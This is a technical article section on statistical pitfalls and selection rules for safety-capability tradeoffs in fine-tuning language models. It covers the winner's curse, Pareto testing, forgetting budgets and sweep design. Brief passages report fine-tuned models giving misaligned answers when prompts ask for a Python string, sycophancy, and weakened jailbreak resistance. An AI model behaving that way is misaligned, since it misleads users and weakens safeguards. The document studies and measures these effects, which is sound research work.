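It is much harder to show that a tradeoff is fixed. A failed search may have missed a better method, and a calculation based on the Fisher matrix holds only near the original model. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits for two fine-tuning strategies that take safety into account. These limits depend on how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and the shape of the alignment loss, so a tradeoff that is fixed for one dataset may change with another.

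The clearest fixed tradeoffs arise when the target task and the protected behaviour require different answers to the same prompt. For example, no method could teach a model the swapped plus and times signs and also keep its original outputs on the same prompts. If the prompt specifies which meaning applies, a model could learn the new one and keep the old one elsewhere. Before attributing a tradeoff to the training method, a team should check whether its reference prompts cover behaviour that the task is supposed to change.

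## Noise and selection in measured frontiers

Every point on a tradeoff curve is an estimate, because a test has a limited number of questions, a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and repeating a training run with the same settings gives slightly different weights. A frontier consists of the best observed points, which tend to be the ones with favourable errors, so it is usually too optimistic.

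### The best of many runs

Suppose a sweep contains 20 configurations with the same true score, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each error has about a 96.4% chance of being below 1.8 points, so the chance that all 20 are below 1.8 points is 0.964²⁰, or about 48%. The highest measured score is therefore at least 1.8 points too high about half the time, and about 1.9 points too high on average.

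This bias is known as the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that it grows with the number of close competitors. The 20 equal configurations are therefore an extreme case. If one configuration is far ahead, it would probably have won without any luck, and the bias nearly disappears. The bias is also smaller if every configuration answers the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. If half of the error variance is shared, the expected excess falls from 1.9 to 1.3 points.

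Many benchmarks have a standard error larger than 1 point. On the 97-question tool-use test from the SDFT experiments, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 97), or 4.8 points, at 67% accuracy. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,200 questions.

A method with more runs gets more chances to be lucky. With equal true scores and an error of 1 point, the best run looks better than it is by the following amounts:

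| Runs | Average excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 2.4 |

If two methods are equally good, one with 80 runs will appear about 0.9 points better than one with 10. *RL's Razor* allowed 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for reinforcement learning, so this kind of luck would have favoured SFT, yet reinforcement learning came out ahead.

More runs may also find a configuration that really is better. Retesting the selected models on fresh questions removes the advantage that came from lucky test scores while keeping any real improvement, but it doesn't remove luck in training. If one run happens to produce an unusually good model, the team can still deploy that model. Someone who wants to recommend the recipe to others has to repeat the training with new random seeds.

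When the winning candidate can't be retested, a wider confidence interval can account for the selection. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, a 95% interval then extends 3.0 standard errors on each side instead of 2.0. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction gives a narrower interval than Bonferroni's when few candidates are close to the winner, and its interval approaches the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead.

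### A tradeoff made of noise

Noise on both axes can create the appearance of a tradeoff where none exists. Suppose the 20 configurations also have the same true off-target loss, and the errors on the two axes are independent. Rank the models by measured gain, starting with the highest. A model is on the frontier only if its measured loss is lower than that of every model ranked above it. The first model always qualifies, the second has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The expected number of models on the frontier is

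1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

Three or four models will therefore seem to offer different tradeoffs between gain and loss, although all 20 are equally good. Those with higher measured gains also have higher measured losses, as on any frontier.

Noise can also misdirect a search that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, tested this on an artificial problem, with noise equal to 5% of each objective's range. A standard method kept searching near points that only appeared to be optimal, and the points on its frontier were clumped together. Their method draws many plausible sets of true scores, computes the frontier for each, and chooses the configuration that would improve these frontiers most on average. It found a well-spread frontier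 on the same problem.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs to measure how often selection on noisy scores does harm. They compared each search's final choice with its earlier choices on new data. In about 60% of searches, no earlier choice did better. In about 10%, the final choice did worse than the default or the first setting tried. These shares exclude searches that never improved noticeably on the starting point, and the rates differed greatly between the studies they reanalysed. Each search had only one objective, so the figures don't directly describe frontiers.

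### Validation frontiers on test data

With one objective, the usual safeguard is to choose a model on validation data and report its score on separate test data. When there are two objectives, validation selects a set of models, and some may dominate others on the test data. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that this leaves no obvious way to score the set.

One tempting solution is to drop the dominated models and compute the hypervolume of the rest. That overstates the result, because a user who saw only the validation scores might have picked one of the dropped models. It also rewards a method for submitting as many models as possible and letting the test data choose among them. Feurer and colleagues propose this protocol instead:

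1. Find the frontier on the validation data and fix its members.
2. Measure those members, and no others, on the test data.
3. Form an optimistic set from the members that no other member dominates on the test data.
4. Form a pessimistic set from the members that do not dominate any other member on the test data.
5. Compute the hypervolume of each set. The difference is the approximation gap.

For example, suppose recipe A's four frontier models score as follows, with the gain first and the loss second. The test scores are invented.

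| Model | Validation | Test | Optimistic set | Pessimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8, 0.5 | 8, 1 | yes | yes |
| P2 | 20, 2 | 18, 3 | yes | yes |
| P4 | 27, 6 | 25, 7 | yes | no |
| P5 | 28, 14 | 24, 13 | no | yes |

On the test data, P4 dominates P5. The hypervolume, measured from a reference point with a gain of 0 and a loss of 15, was 336 on the validation data. On the test data, it was 288 for the optimistic set and 244 for the pessimistic set, a gap of 44.

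The gap detects changes in which models dominate, so it can be zero even when the validation scores were inaccurate. If every model had gained 5 points less on the test data, with no change in loss, none would dominate another and the gap would be zero, but the hypervolume would still have fallen from 336 to 263.5. The gap therefore needs to appear beside the hypervolumes.

Feurer and colleagues tried the protocol on a dataset of 1,000 credit records, 200 of them for validation and 200 for testing. They tuned two simple classifiers, a random forest and a linear model, for precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds). These are the hypervolumes for the random forest:

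| Configurations tried | Validation | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

As the number of configurations increased from 200 to 500, the validation hypervolume rose but the pessimistic hypervolume fell, and the gap between them grew to about 10% of the optimistic hypervolume.

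The protocol can also be used to compare two methods cautiously, by calling one better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, the linear model was better after 50 configurations and the random forest after 200, while the comparison after 500 was inconclusive. The paper also reports an inconclusive result after 100, but its figures put the random forest ahead, 0.597 to 0.580. These comparisons use one split of a single small dataset, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it usually is.

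*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) applied the protocol to language models, to evaluate methods that search for prompts with high accuracy and low running costs. It also introduced noisy R2, a measure that follows a user's decision more closely. For each of many possible preferences between the objectives, noisy R2 picks the best model on the validation data and scores that model on the test data. Suppose a user of recipe A counts one point of loss as 0.1 points of gain. On the validation data, P5 is worth 28 − 1.4 = 26.6 and P4 is worth 26.4, so the user picks P5. On the test data, P5 is worth 22.7 and P4 is worth 24.3. Noisy R2 records 22.7, whereas the optimistic set would count P4.

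### Variation that repeated seeds miss

Papers often draw error bars by repeating each run with different random seeds. Xin and colleagues tested whether that is enough when researchers tune the learning rate on a sparse grid, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They simulated nine such grids by multiplying all three rates by each whole number from 1 to 9, and recorded the best result from each grid. The standard deviation of these nine results was 6 to 7 times the standard deviation across seeds at the best learning rate.

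Suppose results have a standard deviation of 0.1 points across seeds and 0.65 points across grids. If two equally good methods each get their own arbitrary grid, the difference between their best results has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so a 1-point lead is unremarkable. The same lead would be about seven standard deviations if it were judged by single runs that differ only in their seeds.

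The experiment was on translation, so the ratio may differ for fine-tuning. But sparse grids are common there too. In the FINCH comparison, the four learning rates for LoRA were spaced a factor of ten apart. A sparse grid can also miss the best learning rate and make a method look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the bias from the winner's curse. Fresh test questions can't correct this, but trying more learning rates between the existing ones can.

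Variation between seeds also differs from one experiment to another. In Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, each method's results varied little from run to run. In their sycophancy experiment, every method, including plain training on the task data, had wide 95% confidence intervals, so the defences did not cause the instability. They attribute it to the small Gemma model, which generalised very differently from run to run. A team therefore can't estimate its error bars from another experiment, even one that tests the same methods.

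Repeated runs narrow such intervals slowly. With six runs, a 95% interval extends about 1.05 standard deviations on each side of the average, so if sycophancy has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the interval extends about 10 points each way. Low variation between runs can also give false confidence. Every run in the medical experiment used the same questions and judge, so the variation between runs doesn't show how much the results would change with other questions.

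A tradeoff plot needs error bars on both axes because dominance depends on both. P2 appeared to dominate P3, with 2 points more gain and 3 points less loss. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, each difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The difference in loss is then 2.1 standard errors, but the difference in gain is only 1.4 standard errors. It is fairly clear that P2 loses less but not that it gains more, and the evidence for dominance is only as strong as the evidence on the weaker axis, which here is gain.

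The errors on the two axes may also be correlated. If some seeds make a model both learn more and forget more, repeated runs will scatter along the tradeoff curve. Both error bars will then be long, even though every run falls close to the same curve. Plotting the individual runs shows this.

Büssing and colleagues show how much a whole frontier varies by repeating the entire search. They draw one line through the combinations that at least half of the searches reached, and others for the best and worst cases. These lines, called empirical attainment surfaces, use only the optimistic set from each search. The band between them can therefore be narrow even when some of the models a user might have chosen are dominated on the test data.

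### Pareto testing

A team that has to choose a model may not need to know exactly where the frontier lies. It may be enough to know that the chosen model stays within certain limits. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, developed a method that gives a statistical guarantee of this:

1. Divide the evaluation data into two separate parts.
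2. On the first part, measure every configuration and keep those on the frontier.
3. For each of these and each limit, calculate a p-value, which is small if the result would be unlikely from a model that breaks the limit. Take the largest p-value for each configuration, and rank the configurations from the smallest of these to the largest.
4. On the second part, recalculate the p-values and work down the ranking. A configuration passes if its largest p-value is at most δ, the accepted risk of error. Stop at the first failure.
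5. Among the configurations that passed, choose the one that does best on whatever has no limit, such as the target gain. If none passed, choose none.

Suppose a team sets δ = 0.1 and puts limits on forgetting and on misaligned answers. These are invented p-values from the second part of the data:

| Order | Model | Forgetting | Misaligned answers | Larger value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
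| 1 | P1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | pass |
| 2 | P2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | pass |
| 3 | P4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 | fail |
| 4 | P5 | – | – | – | not tested |

The team would choose P2, which has the higher gain of the two that passed. With probability at least 90%, every model that passed is within both limits.

The largest p-value is a safe choice because if a model breaks a limit, the p-value for that limit has at most a 10% chance of being 0.1 or less, and the largest p-value can't be smaller. The fixed order keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 10%, however many models are in the ranking. Testing stops at the first failure, so a false pass can happen only if the first model that really breaks a limit passes, which has at most a 10% chance. This argument requires the order to be independent of the data in the second part, which is why the method divides the data.

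A Bonferroni correction over a sweep of 20 configurations would require a p-value of at most 0.1/20 = 0.005, and only P1 would pass. Pareto testing is less strict, but it depends on a good ranking. If an unlucky result had put P4 first, testing would have stopped before reaching P1 or P2.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reviews this field. In one of its examples, a wireless network had limits on the delay for two classes of users. When only one limit was tested, the chosen setting broke the other in 83% or 87% of 100 repetitions, depending on which was tested, while Pareto testing controlled both.

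An extension replaces the single ranking with a graph, so that one failure stops only the branches that depend on it. The graph can include prior beliefs about which settings are safer, and the guarantee holds even if those beliefs are wrong. But this guarantee is different, because it bounds the expected share of passing configurations that break a limit. With δ = 0.1 and ten passes, one could be bad on average, which is less reassuring for a team that will deploy only one of them.

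The review covers settings that a team can change without retraining, such as a confidence threshold. Fine-tuning is harder because every configuration needs its own training run. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto testing to training settings, including the weights in a training loss. The method uses the limits and the amount of data to estimate which part of the frontier is likely to contain models that pass and perform well, then trains models only in that part. A team that already has fine-tuned checkpoints can apply ordinary Pareto testing to them.

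### Gaps in the guarantee

The guarantee covers the limits but not the target gain. If the team picks the passing model with the highest measured gain, that figure is still subject to the winner's curse and needs to be measured again on fresh data. The guarantee also applies only to the checkpoints the team tested, so it doesn't cover a new model trained with the same recipe and a different seed.

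Measuring rare behaviour takes many test prompts. Even if a model gives no misaligned answers, it takes 230 independent prompts to establish a rate below 1% with δ = 0.1, and about 2,300 for a rate below 0.1%. Asking eight questions hundreds of times each doesn't meet this requirement, because it measures the rate only on those eight questions. If another language model judges the answers, the limit applies to how often the judge labels an answer misaligned, and those labels may be wrong. Farzaneh and Simeone describe methods that use a small set of reliable labels to correct for a judge's bias.

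All these guarantees assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. Farzaneh and Simeone list changes in that distribution as an open problem. For example, the GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code mixed with harmless chat could meet a limit of 1% misaligned answers on the standard questions but would far exceed it on prompts that ask for a Python string.

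A test also can't limit behaviour that nobody measures, such as personality drift in a model tested only for jailbreaks. Azarbal and colleagues call the range of contexts to test "extremely vast", and researchers can't use statistical error control to choose among them.

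## Choosing a training recipe from the curve

A frontier excludes the models that nobody should choose, but it usually leaves several. A team needs a selection rule to pick one, and reasonable rules can select different models on the same curve.

### Selection rules for recipe A

The table applies five rules to the original five checkpoints of recipe A. Two of the rules set a limit, and a limit on the loss is called a forgetting budget.

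| Rule | Choice | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | P5 | 28 | 14 |
| Highest gain − loss | P4 | 27 | 6 |
| Highest gain − 2 × loss | P2 | 20 | 2 |
| Highest gain with a loss of at most 2 | P2 | 20 | 2 |
| Lowest loss with a gain of at least 25 | P4 | 27 | 6 |

The weighted rules depend on the exchange rate between neighbouring models, which is the extra gain per extra point of loss. The rate is 8 between P1 and P2, 1.75 between P2 and P4, and 0.125 between P4 and P5. If the team subtracts λ points of gain for each point of loss, moving to the next model is worthwhile if the rate is above λ. The team chooses P5 if λ is below 0.125, P4 if it is between 0.125 and 1.75, P2 if it is between 1.75 and 8, and P1 if it is between 8 and 16. Above 16, P1's gain of 8 doesn't make up for its loss of 0.5, so the team should keep the original model.

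These ranges are wide, so the team doesn't need a precise value for λ. To choose between P2 and P4, for example, it only has to decide whether a point of loss matters more than 1.75 points of gain.

Comparing neighbours works only if the rate keeps falling along the frontier. With the hypothetical checkpoint P6 (23, 4.5) included, the rate rises from 1.2 between P2 and P6 to 2.67 between P6 and P4. At λ = 1.5, a team that compared P2 only with P6 would stop at P2, although P4 has a higher score. P6 never has the highest score at any value of λ, but a team with a forgetting budget of 5 points would choose it.

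A budget needs no exchange rate, and *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for steering. But a small change in the budget can greatly reduce the gain. Lowering recipe A's budget from 2 to 1.9 points changes the choice from P2 to P1, whose gain is 12 points lower. P2's measured loss is also exactly 2 points, so its true loss could easily be over budget. Pareto testing addresses this problem.

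For the small-learning-rate baseline in their FINCH experiments, Prashant and colleagues used the highest rate that stayed within a loss budget of 2 points. On the author facts, Qwen3-4B trained at this rate had 8.1 points less loss than with ordinary SFT but also 17.7 points less gain, so it gave up 2.2 points of gain for each point of loss avoided. On chemistry, the same model gave up only 0.5 points of gain for each point of loss avoided. The same budget can therefore lead to very different tradeoffs between gain and loss. Choosing by gain minus loss would favour ordinary SFT on the author facts and the small rate on chemistry.

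### A selection study on three tasks

Joshi and colleagues applied such rules to real sweeps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar-exam questions, using SFT and SDFT, the self-distillation method. The SFT sweep covered seven learning rates and three batch sizes, for a total of 21 configurations. The SDFT sweep had 42 because it also included two settings for how quickly the teacher follows the student.

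Retention was the average score on nine groups of abilities: coding, instruction-following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, resolving ambiguous pronouns, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks and handling of harmful requests. Joint utility was the gain on the new task minus the drop in retention, which is the weighted rule with λ = 1. The researchers chose configurations on validation data and tested them on separate data, except for tool use, where they had only 97 questions and used them for both.

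Cells with two numbers show the gain and then the average loss, in points. The budget columns show only the gain.

| Task and method | Joint utility | Gain alone | Budget of 2 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6, 1.4 | 36.8, 8.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0, 3.2 | 38.3, 6.4 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5, 2.8 | 28.5, 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5, 2.1 | 28.5, 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
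| Bar exam, SFT | 23.3, 9.9 | 23.3, 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 26.7, 5.4 | 26.8, 8.5 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

On chemistry, choosing the SFT model by gain alone added 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of loss. That is about 0.3 points gained for each point lost, which makes sense only for a team that cares little about the model's other abilities. In three of the six rows, both rules led to the same configuration, but a team can't tell whether they will agree without testing retention.

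SDFT has a clear advantage on the bar exam. Under joint utility, it gained 3.4 points more than SFT and lost 4.5 points less. With a budget of 3 points, it gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3. The joint utility result is more reliable, because the other depends heavily on the size of the budget. With a budget of 2 points, SDFT's lead shrinks to 1.3 points, about the size of the variation between its runs. SDFT also had twice as many configurations, which gave it more chances to land just within a budget. An SFT run at an untested learning rate might have gained more than 7.3 points within the 3-point budget.

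Many of the bar-exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so these gains partly reflect recall. The comparison is still useful to a team that wants a model to absorb a body of material, but it is weaker evidence about legal reasoning.

### Weighted sums and separate limits

Joint utility gives equal weight to the new task and the average of nine abilities, so each ability counts a ninth as much as the new task. If the new task is chemistry, a 9-point drop in the handling of harmful requests would lower joint utility by the same amount as a 1-point drop in chemistry.

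Gains can also offset losses in the average. In the SFT model chosen by joint utility on chemistry, the score for handling harmful requests fell by 2.1 points and resistance to jailbreaks by 3.6, but a 5.8-point gain in coding cancelled both. Instruction-following fell by 9 points, yet the average fell by only 1.4, within a budget of 2.

Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, is a starker example. After Joshi and colleagues trained it on the bar exam with SDFT, the model chosen by joint utility lost 3.0 points on average, but its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 32.8% to 16.7%.

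Separate limits prevent this kind of offsetting. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that teams should use limits for requirements they are unwilling to trade away and weighted sums for preferences, partly for accountability. If a team lowers the weight on unsafe responses, the model may become slightly more helpful but give a few unsafe responses. That change looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from zero to 1% is a visible decision that others can question.

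A second reason is that the best model within a limit may be one that no weighted sum selects, such as P6. A third is the cost of finding a suitable weight during training. In one of their examples, a network had to have at least half of its weights set to zero, and finding a penalty strength that achieved this took seven training runs. The alternative is to adjust the penalty strength λ as training proceeds:

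λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

Here g is the current value of the restricted quantity, ε is its limit, and η is a step size. The penalty grows while the model is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. In a small classification test, the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. The adaptive method hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, while none of 20 fixed penalties did. The closest fixed penalty overshot the target and gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the adaptive method. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

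The argument about extra training is weaker when a team chooses among models it has already trained, since trying another λ then takes no training. The accountability argument still applies. A model trained under a limit still needs testing, because it can meet the limit on its training data and break it on new prompts.

Limits may rule out every useful model. If the team allows no ability to fall by more than 5 points, all six of the 7-billion-parameter models chosen by joint utility fail, because their instruction-following fell by between 7 and 23 points. A gentler run might pass. In the tool-use rerun, the SFT model trained at the lower rate gained 25 points on the task and lost only 3.4 points on instruction-following, though the researchers reported only six benchmarks for it.

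Measurement error makes separate limits on each ability harder to apply than one limit on the average. The validation sets in this study have 250 to 503 questions per ability, so each score has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. The average of the nine scores has a standard error of only about 0.8 points if the errors are independent. If measurement error gives an acceptable model a 5% chance of failing each of nine limits, the model has a 37% chance of failing at least one. A team that sets limits on single abilities therefore needs larger tests for those abilities, or fewer limits.

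A minimum gain can rule out models too. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, wanted models for simulating how misinformation spreads. The models had to become more willing to accept false claims written in a certain style, such as an appeal to authority, without changing much overall. A configuration qualified if it met two conditions:

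|change in accuracy| ≤ ε and rise in acceptance of false claims ≥ δ

The user sets both ε and δ. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the comparison model, and the average probability of accepting a false claim in the target style rose by up to 5.3 points. With Mistral-7B, that probability fell, so De Lima and colleagues judged the model unsuitable. The accuracy limit was easy to meet because the Llama comparison model scored about 54% on a two-way choice, barely better than guessing, and had little accuracy to lose.

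As a practical compromise, the team can set limits on the few behaviours it won't trade away and use a weighted sum for the rest. If no model meets the limits, the team can extend the sweep, try another method or keep the original model. It can also loosen a limit, provided it records the change and the reason.

### Testing fewer abilities

Testing every configuration on nine groups of abilities takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the nine scores rose and fell together across their sweeps, which suggests that a few could stand in for the rest.

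The researchers tried all 84 sets of three abilities on the chemistry runs. With 23 of these sets, joint utility led to the same SFT and SDFT configurations as the full suite. From these, they chose general knowledge, mathematics and the handling of harmful requests. They then used only these three abilities for tool use and the bar exam, and again arrived at the full-suite choice for both methods. Of the 23 sets, 12 did equally well on both tasks and the other 11 each lost less than 1.4 points of joint utility, so the result was not just due to a lucky pick.

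The three abilities work less well for checking a forgetting budget. On the bar exam, the SDFT model chosen by joint utility lost 5.4 points across the full suite but only 2.9 across these three, mainly because they leave out instruction-following, which fell by 23 points. A team with a 3-point budget that measured only these three abilities would wrongly accept this model. A small suite can rank configurations well enough but still estimate the total loss poorly, so the team should run the full suite on the final candidates.

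Earlier work found a similar pattern across tasks. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 passages of the original training text. They approximated the forgetting of passage j after task i by a sum of three products:

z(i, j) ≈ α₁(i)β₁(j) + α₂(i)β₂(j) + α₃(i)β₃(j)

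If one product explained all the variation, some passages would be more fragile than others whatever the model learned. One product explained more than half of it, and three explained about 69%. Because the pattern is regular, Jin and Ren could measure forgetting on 30 examples after a new task and estimate it for the rest. They also predicted which previously correct answers a model would lose, with a best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing.

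They found that the similarity between a task and a passage barely predicted forgetting, with correlations below 0.1, so a team can't choose a small suite by looking for abilities that resemble the target task. The pattern of forgetting was also less regular in newer and more capable models. In a comparison on 19 tasks, three products explained over 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for OLMo 2. A small suite that worked for one model may therefore miss more in its successor.

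### Training fewer configurations

Joshi and colleagues also propose a search that trains only part of the sweep. It starts with the smallest batch size because, at learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, small batches generally gained at least as much as large ones without extra loss.

1. Train at the middle learning rate on the list, using the smallest batch size.
2. If the average loss exceeds 2 points, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones. Repeat until no rates remain.
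3. Take the run with the highest joint utility and train once more at its learning rate with the next batch size up.
4. If that improves the utility, repeat the search at the larger batch size. If not, stop.

With seven learning rates, steps 1 and 2 take three runs and step 3 takes one. When the researchers checked the method against their completed SFT sweeps, it stopped after 4 of the 21 configurations on every task. On chemistry and tool use, it found a model with the same utility as the best in the sweep. On the bar exam, it fell 2.72 points short of the full sweep's 13.4, a loss of about a fifth.

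The bar-exam result probably comes from a mismatch between the search and the selection rule. The SFT run with the highest joint utility lost 9.9 points, so a search that reverses at a loss of 2 points is likely to miss it. The method suits a team that will accept a loss of up to about 2 points. A team willing to accept a larger loss for a larger gain should raise the threshold in step 2.

### Tolerance to poor tuning

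A recipe with the best frontier may reach it at only one or two configurations. If a team can afford only a few runs, a recipe that works reasonably well across many settings may serve it better. Suppose recipes C and D have these joint utilities at five learning rates, from lowest to highest:

| Recipe | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 | Rate 4 | Rate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 12 | 20 | 4 | −10 |
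| D | 12 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 12 |

C has the better best result, 20 against 18. But if the team tries some of the rates at random and keeps the best model, it can expect these utilities:

| Rates tried | Recipe C | Recipe D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 18.0 |

D is the better choice for up to three runs, and C for four or more. If each run with D takes 1.9 times as much compute as a run with C, D's advantage ends sooner. With enough compute for two runs of C or one of D, D is still slightly better (15.0 against 13.2). With enough for four runs of C or two of D, C is better (18.4 against 16.7).

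SDFT resembles recipe D in some respects. On all three tasks, Joshi and colleagues found that the range of learning rates between mild forgetting (a 2-point loss) and severe forgetting (a 12-point loss) was wider with SDFT than with SFT. They also marked the learning rates that scored within 3 points of the best on the new task, since a team that tested only that task might pick any of them. The largest loss from forgetting among these rates is a useful measure of tolerance, because it is the worst such a team could incur.

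Despite SDFT's tolerance, the team still needs to test retention. On the bar exam, choosing the SDFT model by gain alone added 0.1 points of gain and 3.1 points of loss. SDFT also has an extra setting, the speed at which the teacher follows the student, and tuning it uses up some of the runs that the tolerance saves.

How much more compute SDFT takes than SFT depends on how much testing a team does. The estimate of 1.9 times SFT's compute covers only training. With evaluation, which is the same for both methods, Joshi and colleagues put the figure at 1.3 times. This implies that evaluation took about twice as much compute as SFT training. If a smaller suite cut evaluation compute to a third, SDFT's total would rise to about 1.5 times that of SFT. A smaller suite therefore strengthens the case for using SFT and putting the saved compute into a wider sweep.

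Tolerance matters most when tuning is impractical. A company that fine-tunes models on thousands of customers' datasets may have to use one default configuration for all of them, and a method with a sharp peak would do badly on many. Tolerance also helps when a team cares about abilities it has no tests for, because it can't tune for those. If a team has good tests for the behaviour it wants to keep and will use one model for a long time, a full sweep is easier to justify, and a better frontier is usually worth more than tolerance.
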